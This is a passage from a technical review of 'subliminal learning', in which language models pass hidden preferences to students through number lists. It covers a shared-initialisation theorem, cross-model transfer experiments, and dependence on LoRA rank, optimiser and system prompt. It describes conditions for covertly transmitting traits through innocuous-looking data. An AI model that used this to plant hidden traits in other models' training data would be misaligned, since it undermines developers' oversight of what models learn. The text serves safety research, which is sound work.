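Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between copies of the same base model but not between different models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model (as restated by Dubiński and colleagues). They also proved a theorem that seems to explain why. If the student starts from the weights the teacher had before it acquired its trait, a small training step on the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher. Later experiments did find transfer between models with different weights, but it was usually much weaker.

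### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

An invented network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates the theorem. Its score for "owl" is $2a+b$ and its score for "7" is $a-b$. To make the teacher prefer owls, one training step raises $a$ by 0.2 and $b$ by 0.1. This raises the teacher's "owl" score by 0.5 and, as a side effect, its "7" score by 0.1.

The student starts with the teacher's original weights and learns only to match the higher score for "7". The smallest change that does this raises $a$ by 0.05 and lowers $b$ by 0.05, which also raises the student's "owl" score by 0.05. If the score for "7" had been $b-a$ instead, the teacher's step would have lowered it by 0.1. The student would have matched the lower score by making the same changes to its weights, so its "owl" score would still have risen by 0.05. The sign of the link between "owl" and "7" doesn't matter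 because it applies once in the teacher's training and again in the student's, and so cancels out.

For a larger network, let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix of how much each copied output changes with each weight. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A student that minimises the squared difference changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

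$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the copied outputs. If the teacher acquired the trait in a single gradient step, $\Delta$ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so the student's step strengthens the trait too. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as a guarantee about one step on any output the teacher generates.

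The guarantee depends on both models having the same $J$. Suppose another student has the same "owl" score, $2a+b$, but its score for "7" is $a-3b$. To raise its "7" score by 0.1, the student raises $a$ by 0.01 and lowers $b$ by 0.03, which lowers its "owl" score by 0.01. With different weights, the student's preference can therefore move either way. But the theorem does not rule out transfer between such models. If pretraining gives them similar links between owls and numbers, the student will still tend to move towards the trait.

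### What the theorem leaves open

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, note that the proof evaluates the gradient only at the shared initial weights, so it does not guarantee that later steps also move the student towards the trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives the student a clearer signal, but practical training may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

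The derivation also assumes that the student trains on the teacher's output probabilities, not on sampled tokens. If tokens are sampled at temperature 1, the average hard-label step equals the soft-label step, so the guarantee holds on average, although any single token can push the student in the wrong direction.

For greedy labels, the earlier argument about steering vectors applies with $\Delta$ in place of the vector, if $\Delta$ is small. The guarantee is then relative to a control student, and only divergence tokens contribute to it.

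The theorem also applies directly only to teachers that acquired their trait through training, not to the prompted teacher in the original owl experiment. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the untrained student, so there is no $\Delta$ for the student to move along. The steering-vector account fills this gap, because adding a constant vector to a model's activations amounts to changing a bias term.

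### Evidence from image classifiers

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment lasts beyond the first step. They used a small network with thirteen outputs, ten for the handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

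The gradient the student followed was usually aligned, though very weakly, with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. Their inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but their mean cosine similarity was only 0.0075. For comparison, two random directions in the space of the network's roughly 270,000 weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative.

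This weak alignment seems to have produced the transfer. Whenever the two gradients agreed, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the student's step that lay along the digit-recognition gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still learned to match the spare outputs just as well. The intervention did slightly more than remove the alignment, because it kept the steps that worked against digit recognition. Weakening the alignment early in training, with a penalty that kept the spare outputs close to their original values, reduced accuracy only to 49.0%.

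Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain why the alignment might persist. They describe the link between the digit outputs and the spare outputs with a matrix $M$, known as a cross-task kernel. It measures how far a step that changes one set of outputs also changes the other. With shared weights and a single step, the student's digit scores change by $MM^\top$ times the push that the teacher's training gave them. For any push $u$,

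$$u^\top MM^\top u = \lVert M^\top u\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the change cannot oppose the teacher's training. This is the two-weight example again, with many links instead of one.

Over many steps, two other terms appear. One arises because the teacher's and student's versions of $M$ drift apart, and the other because the teacher's training on other images adds changes that have little to do with the image in question. Li and colleagues argue that these terms mostly average out while the $MM^\top$ term accumulates, which would explain a weak but lasting alignment. They assume this averaging in their derivation and do not prove it.

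In their own experiment, a student with the teacher's initial weights reached 75.16% accuracy, and one with different initial weights reached 9.52%, no better than chance. They conclude that shared initialisation is strictly required. However, starting from different weights changes every layer at once, so the comparison cannot show which layers need to match.

Brockers and colleagues tested the layers separately by giving the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time. In their terms, the auxiliary head produces the spare outputs and the class head produces the digit outputs.

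| Part of the student with new random weights | Effect on digit recognition |
|---|---|
| One or both hidden layers | Weaker, but recovers with enough spare outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much weaker |
| Class head | No better than chance, however many spare outputs there are |

The class head never changes while the student trains on noise. If its weights are random, it cannot classify the digits correctly, even from a perfect copy of the teacher's internal representation. This alone could explain the failure that Li and colleagues observed.

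The hidden layers can differ because the auxiliary head works like a fixed set of measurements of the representation. A student that matches enough of these measurements must build a similar representation, whatever weights it uses, and a matching class head can then use it. Transfer also occurred when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network. Sharing hidden layers reduced the number of measurements the student needed. With fully shared initial weights and enough noise images, a student with a single spare output reached about 83% accuracy.

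Sharing all the initial weights did not guarantee transfer either. When Brockers and colleagues made the final hidden layer very wide, the teacher still learned the digits but the student's accuracy collapsed, mainly because noisy gradients moved the student's auxiliary head away from the teacher's during training.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about hard distillation, because the students matched exact output values, whereas a hard label gives only the token the teacher wrote. An alignment as weak as 0.0075 might be hard to detect beneath the noise of sampled labels, and greedy labels discard most of the output values. Language models also have no separate heads for the trait and the carrier data. Brockers and colleagues suggest, but did not test in language models, that the output vectors for numbers could act as the auxiliary head and those for animals as the class head.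 If so, models with similar output layers might pass on traits even if their hidden layers differ.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen, but with teacher and student from the same model. Their account predicts stronger transfer from varied, unstructured prompts, which should activate more of the network. Students of a teacher that preferred cats named cats in 90.8% of answers when the training data came from number prompts, 63.1% with random gibberish and 34.3% with medical questions. The difference between number prompts and medical questions fits the prediction, but a medical question also leaves the teacher fewer free choices, so the position-based account would predict the same difference.

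### Number lists passed between different models

Tang and colleagues ran the most thorough test with hard labels. They passed number lists between small base models that differed in initial weights, order of pretraining data, pretraining corpus, size or architecture.

For each pairing of a teacher's model with a student's model, they trained students from several biased teachers under at least 30 combinations of training settings. Under each combination, they also trained a control student on numbers generated by the untuned model. A student counted as an "exceedance" if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student in its pairing did. A student's gain is the probability it gave the target animal minus the probability given by the control with the same settings.

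| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
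| Different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Between sizes or architectures** | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

Some students will beat every control by luck. To estimate how many, Tang and colleagues repeatedly picked a random student from each group with the same settings and treated it as the control. For Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control. In 95% of the random relabellings, no more than 586 did. In every row of the table, more students beat every control than in 95% of the relabellings, so transfer occurred in every condition.

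The measure is good at detecting transfer that happens only in some runs, but it can give a misleading picture of the typical size of the effect. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, which in the fourth row is more than 80% of them. They also combine preferences for different animals, which transfer to very different degrees. For dogs alone, the median gain was 49.0 points with the same model and 5.6 points when initial weights and data order both differed. That is a ninefold difference, compared with more than fortyfold in the combined figures. A few students of unrelated models also gained far more than the median, up to 61.1 points.

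"Same initial weights" in the table refers to the random values a model has before pretraining. A student's fine-tuning on number lists starts from the pretrained model, so only the same-model rows meet the theorem's condition. In Pythia, however, the original random values still mattered after pretraining. When the teacher and student had different data orders, the average gain for dogs was 6.8 points higher if both had started from the same random values. OLMo showed no detectable benefit from sharing them.

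The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required up to 20 passes through the data, which damaged the students' general language ability. However, an effect was detectable after shorter training, and OLMo students lost little of this ability.

There is less evidence from larger, instruction-tuned models, but it supports the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer through number lists between different base models, and report that Schrodi and colleagues did too. Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose, such as the preference data that logit-linear selection picks out. But Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often spot traces of the preference in such text, so this transfer may not depend on the hidden links that number lists rely on.

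The result was very different when Tang and colleagues trained students on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities. The bear preference passed on in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of them, the student acquired more of it than from a teacher built on its own base model. Much of this success probably comes from the teacher's probability for "bear" itself, which means the same thing in every model with a compatible tokenizer, so the result is weak evidence about number lists.

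### Good teachers and good students

Transfer between two models can be weak even when their weights are compatible, because the teacher's numbers may carry little of the preference or the student may respond weakly to numbers from any teacher.

Tang and colleagues separated these possibilities using checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining. Teachers built on early checkpoints learned the preference almost perfectly but passed on little of it to students from the same checkpoint. The researchers also paired checkpoints in every combination and found that the ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one develop at different times. For example, numbers from teachers at 85,000 steps had more effect on later students than on students at 85,000 steps, which learned little from any teacher.

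The strength of transfer was approximately the product of a factor for the teacher's checkpoint and a factor for the student's, corrected for how close the two checkpoints were. This model predicted between 90% and 97% of the variation in transfer strength across pairings left out of the fit. The two-weight example suggests why the factors multiply. The teacher's factor would measure how strongly the preference changes the teacher's numbers, and the student's factor would measure how strongly learning those numbers changes the student's preference.

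Differences in these abilities can outweigh the advantage of shared weights. Tang and colleagues pretrained new models with the same nominal settings as Pythia-160M. One transmitted preferences well but did not hold on to them as a student. After 10 to 20 passes through numbers from teachers built on this model, two students built on other models preferred dogs more strongly than the student built on the same model. But the same-model student stayed ahead throughout training in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons.

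A failed transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen is therefore hard to interpret by itself. It would be better evidence of incompatible weights if, with the same trait and training settings, the same GPT-4.1 lists had passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 student and the same Qwen model had learned it well from its own teacher.

### Why the signal weakens between models

Blank and colleagues attribute the weakening to the accidental effects of steering vectors. A vector for happiness should make any model write more cheerfully, but its effect on numbers depends on that model's weights. To test this, they extracted vectors for four animals and six emotions from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They then measured how well each model predicted text written by a biased teacher, with and without its own vector for the same trait. The score is the relative reduction in loss,

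$$\frac{L_{\text{unsteered}} - L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token. A positive score means that the vector helps the model predict the text.

The vectors reliably helped each model predict text from its own biased teacher. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists, as one would expect if the two models' traits affect numbers differently. Within the OLMo family, the vectors for Instruct and Think each helped their own model predict the other's numbers.

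However, OLMo's vectors also failed to help OLMo predict Qwen's unfiltered text, where the trait could appear openly. If the vectors differed only in their accidental effects, they should have helped there. Some of the failure on numbers may therefore come from vectors that were too strong or poorly matched to Qwen's version of the trait. The test measures whether the signal is recognisable. It involved no student training, so it doesn't show whether a student would learn the signal.

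Hadley and Gultepe take a stronger view. They treat the teacher as close to a random network that turns each system prompt into an arbitrary shift in its numbers. Even prompts about similar animals, such as lions and tigers, may produce unrelated shifts. In their view, only a student with the same arbitrary connections could recover the animal from the shift. Their finding that noise in the shared weights strengthens transfer supports this view. Adding different noise to the teacher and the student would test it more directly, since transfer should weaken if the connections have to match.

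The argument that transfer requires shared initialisation holds only if the relevant connections do not arise naturally when models train on similar data. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some do, because preferences passed between models that started from different random weights. The connections may also be partly meaningful. Kim and Choi found that teachers told to love large animals write larger numbers, a link that many models could learn from ordinary text. However, removing that difference did not reduce transfer.

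When a student starts with the teacher's original weights, the bias is the only systematic difference between the labels and the student's own predictions. A student from another model is also trained on every other difference in how the two models write numbers. Learning those differences could move it far from its starting point and obscure a small shift towards the trait.

Shared weights therefore help but aren't necessary, even when the student sees only number lists. They ensure that the student starts training with the teacher's link between the animal and its numbers. Models with different weights can pass on the preference only if they acquired similar links during pretraining, and most of the pairs tested so far seem to share only a few.

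## How far the effect depends on the training method

Even when teacher and student start from identical weights, the same number lists can pass on a preference in one training run but not in another. Nief and colleagues conclude from such cases that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, the fine-tuning method used in most of these experiments. Other researchers have since produced the effect without LoRA, although it often takes more data or a different learning rate.

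### Transfer at different LoRA ranks

LoRA's update to each weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, so the update can change a layer's output in at most $r$ directions. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, full fine-tuning trains about 12.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 update trains about 57,000.

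Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 lists at ranks from 1 to 512, with a learning rate of 0.0002. The table shows the share of answers that named the teacher's animal.

| Rank | Wolf | Cat | Eagle | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 10.7% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.3% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
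| 64 | 46.3% | 10.6% | 35.3% | 21.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 1.4% | 71.9% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% |

The wolf preference peaks at 50.4% at rank 32 and falls to 10.3% at rank 512, close to where it started. The other animals follow a similar curve but peak at different ranks. With full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, the effect disappears.

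Nief and colleagues suggest that the best rank, like the best sampling temperature, depends on how confident the models are at the digits where they disagree, and that a preference spread over several digits may need a higher rank. They have not tested this.

Some students named the animal less often than the untrained model did. At rank 256, for example, the rate for cats fell from 9.5% to 1.2%. Without a control student at each rank, it is hard to tell whether these students learned no preference or whether some other effect of training on numbers outweighed the preference they learned.

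### Learning rate and amount of data

Using one learning rate for every rank makes the comparison between ranks less fair than it looks. Nief and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, so the factor $\alpha/r$ is always 1 and the update $BA$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, each the product of one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. Their optimiser, a version of Adam, moves each piece at roughly the same speed whatever the rank, so a student with more pieces changes faster overall. A learning rate that suits rank 32 may therefore be too low for rank 2.

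Later informal experiments on Qwen, using 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher and a learning rate of 0.0002, reproduced the rise and fall in preference transfer as rank increased. When the experimenter chose the best learning rate for each rank and discarded students that no longer wrote coherent prose, students trained at low ranks also picked up the preference. But at rank 256 and with full fine-tuning, no learning rate worked.

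More data solved that problem, and with 250,000 lists, preferences for owls and dogs passed on at every rank tested, from 2 to 256. With full fine-tuning, the effect approached the same level as the number of lists grew towards a million. Repeating the same lists helped less than adding new ones. At high ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes through 25,800. The comparison with the largest datasets is imperfect because the smaller ones came from an earlier release, in which a shared random seed had made the lists less varied.

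These results suggest that a student with a lower rank needs less data. That fits Chen and colleagues' account of label noise, since a student that can change in more directions picks up more noise in total, and only new lists average it out. However, their analysis covers a single vector, so applying it to millions of weights is an inference. Low rank also doesn't help in every setting. In the same informal experiments, students trained on selected preference pairs instead of number lists picked up more of the owl preference at higher ranks, at least in open-ended answers.

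### Full fine-tuning with a stronger signal

Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning failed to pass on preferences from prompted teachers in Qwen, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. But with steered teachers and 100,000 lists, fully fine-tuned students learned the steering vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 for every trait, compared with above 0.5 for LoRA. Their behaviour also shifted, though less often than with LoRA. Blank and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning copies a prompted teacher's vector too weakly for the preference to show.

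Morgulis and Hewitt needed only 10,000 number lists. They also steered their teachers, using the strongest vector that didn't spoil the lists. Full fine-tuning passed on the preferences in all four models tested, including Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. With prompted teachers, only Qwen had shown meaningful transfer, even with LoRA. The amount of data full fine-tuning needs therefore seems to depend on how strongly and simply the bias affects the teacher.

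Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA. Nief and colleagues' claim holds more narrowly, for prompted teachers and about ten thousand lists, the setting of most of the original experiments with open models.

### Changing the system prompt

A student may show a preference under one system prompt but not another. Qwen's default prompt is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Nief and colleagues trained students with this prompt, a version that names ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, or an empty prompt, then tested each student with all three. The table shows how often rank-32 students named a wolf when their teacher loved wolves.

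| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student trained with the Qwen prompt named wolves in 19.9% of answers under the ChatGPT prompt, and the student trained with an empty prompt did so almost as often. About 19% may therefore be how often Qwen names wolves under that prompt, rather than a sign of a weakened preference. If so, changing the prompt removed nearly all of the effect.

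Using the same prompt in training and testing does not guarantee transfer. When both used the ChatGPT prompt, the owl preference never rose above 1.5% at any rank.

The wording of the prompt also matters, in ways that are hard to predict. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised the highest rate for owls from 21.4% to 41.9%, but the rate for cats never exceeded 2.6%. Nief and colleagues observe that prompts generally have weaker effects when they don't name a model or other entity. Eagles were an exception. Their rate rose to 46.2% with a prompt of meaningless sentences about ceiling fans and carburettors, but only to 14.9% with the Claude prompt.

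The effect also appears when the text is outside the system prompt at test time. For students trained with the default system prompt, the rate of owl answers was 57.9% when that prompt's text was at the start of the user's message instead.

### Switching on the adapter at one word

Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA adapter on and off at individual tokens while the student answered, to find where the trained weights have their effect. The student kept most of its preference for cats or eagles when the adapter was on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, but very little when it was on everywhere except "Qwen".

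They narrowed the location further, to the feed-forward layers in the first half of the network. These layers process each token separately, while the attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Using the adapter only in those early feed-forward layers, and only at "Qwen", recovered the effect.

This helps to explain how training on numbers can affect an answer about animals. A language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The system prompt comes before the user's message, so the activations at "Qwen" in the system prompt are the same whether the user asks for numbers or for a favourite animal. If training changes those activations so that the teacher's digits become more likely, the same change is present when the student answers the question about animals. The attention layers can then carry it forward to the answer.

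The adapter's weights are the same at every token. They produce the shift that matters at the word "Qwen", but it would be misleading to say that the trait is stored in that word. Nief and colleagues showed this by copying the early feed-forward outputs from a trained student with the Qwen prompt into an untrained model with the ChatGPT prompt. The untrained model then showed the preference, even when they inserted the outputs at many other tokens. Inserting them at the last token before the answer did not work, which suggests that attention has to process the signal first.

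Students trained with an empty system prompt can still acquire a preference. The effect then came from the adapter at the fixed markers that separate the parts of a conversation, which appear in both training and testing. When Nief and colleagues also removed these markers, the effect disappeared.

That last result does not hold for every model. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on plain text with no system prompt or conversation markers. The training prompts were phrases such as "Here is a number sequence:" followed by numbers, and the test prompts were unfinished sentences such as "My favorite animal species is the". The students still acquired the teacher's preference for dogs. Qwen students may therefore usually acquire the trait at fixed shared tokens, but subliminal learning in general may not require them. The teachers in this experiment had a much stronger bias than most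 prompted teachers, which may have made shared context less important.

### Plain gradient descent

Most of these experiments use Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's update. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight in proportion to its gradient:

$$\text{SGD: } \Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, g_i \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \Delta\theta_i \approx -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}$$

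Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$, and $m_i$ and $v_i$ are running averages of the gradient and its square.

Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another has a steady gradient of 0.01. Adam moves both by about the same amount at each step, while SGD moves the first a thousand times as far. Raising SGD's learning rate enough to move the second weight could make the first overshoot and destabilise training.

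Blank and colleagues found that plain SGD did not pass on the cat preference in Qwen, even when they adjusted the learning rate so that its final training loss was similar to Adam's. The student therefore learned to predict the numbers about as well without acquiring the preference. The researchers attribute the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA weights, whose exceptionally large gradients dominate the SGD updates and outweigh the weak push towards the teacher's steering vector.

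Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and applying the same fixed scaling to all the others. The students acquired the preference. This is good evidence that Adam helps by restraining these outliers, because the remaining weights did not need individually adjusted updates. It does not explain why the outliers don't carry the trait, and the researchers say they have no principled explanation for why the scaling is necessary.

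Other experiments show that SGD can pass on preferences. Nief and colleagues report that in Qwen, SGD and another optimiser, Muon, did so about as well as Adam. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the SGD result with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt got SGD to pass on preferences from steered teachers in all four of their models, after searching for a suitable learning rate. They used 0.3 for three models and 1.0 for the fourth, compared with 0.0002 to 0.0009 for Adam. This large difference is not surprising in itself, because Adam divides by the size of the gradient and SGD does not.

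Morgulis and Hewitt tested SGD only with LoRA, and full fine-tuning only with Adam. Tang and colleagues used neither LoRA nor Adam, and passed on a preference to Pythia-160M through full fine-tuning with plain SGD. They also needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA or Adam, though Pythia-160M is a very small model. It is still unclear why two groups got opposite results from SGD with prompted Qwen teachers.

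### Whether the trait attaches to the task or the prompt

If a teacher always had the same bias, its lists don't show what the bias depends on. The student might learn to apply it whenever it writes numbers, or whenever a particular word appears in the prompt. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that which condition the student learns can determine whether the trait appears in testing.

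The experimenters told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for users named Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps did not produce this effect.

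Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. In an invented example, the student predicts how German the teacher is from two features, the number task (value 3) and the name Michael (value 1). Both are always present in the first dataset, so many pairs of weights fit equally well. The penalty favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which attributes 90% of the effect to the task and 10% to the name. Ordinary questions do not involve the number task, so only the name's 10% remains. The added lists have the task without the name and show no German bias, so the regression can now fit both kinds of list only by attributing the effect to the name.

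In the usual animal experiments, the number task and the system prompt also always occur together. The student may tie the preference to the task, in which case it will not show up in answers to questions about animals, or to the system prompt, in which case it will show up only under that prompt. Nief and colleagues found the second pattern. If the model is right, adding unbiased lists written under a different system prompt would strengthen the preference under the original one.

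### Which explanations predict this sensitivity

The frequency-based and position-based accounts describe the data, so they explain little about the effect of the training method. When a student trained on the same lists acquires a preference at rank 32 but not at rank 512, the lists' contents cannot explain the difference. The position-based account does offer a reason why new lists help more than repeated ones. New lists contain new divergence tokens, and each one helps rule out other biases the teacher might have had. But the account does not explain why low ranks need fewer of them.

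Token entanglement in the output layer also doesn't predict how the effect depends on rank. Nief and colleagues kept that layer frozen, so the links between numbers and animals were the same in every student. These links could still produce a preference that appears only under the system prompt used in training, if the student learned to favour the teacher's numbers only under that prompt.

The steering-vector account predicts that a very low-rank LoRA update should be enough, because the student needs to learn only one direction per layer. This holds once the learning rate is high enough. Nief and colleagues also found that the single strongest direction in each LoRA update reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64. However, a vector added equally at every token should produce the preference under any system prompt. The results fit better if the student adds the vector mainly at familiar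 tokens, such as "Qwen", and attention carries it to other tokens.

The shared-initialisation theorem concerns a small step of ordinary gradient descent and does not require LoRA or Adam, so it seems to predict the opposite of what Blank and colleagues found. The failures they report do not refute it, because a movement in the right direction can be too small to change any answers. Liu and colleagues' drift equation can fit all of these results, but it does not predict how its terms will change with the rank, the optimiser or the prompt.
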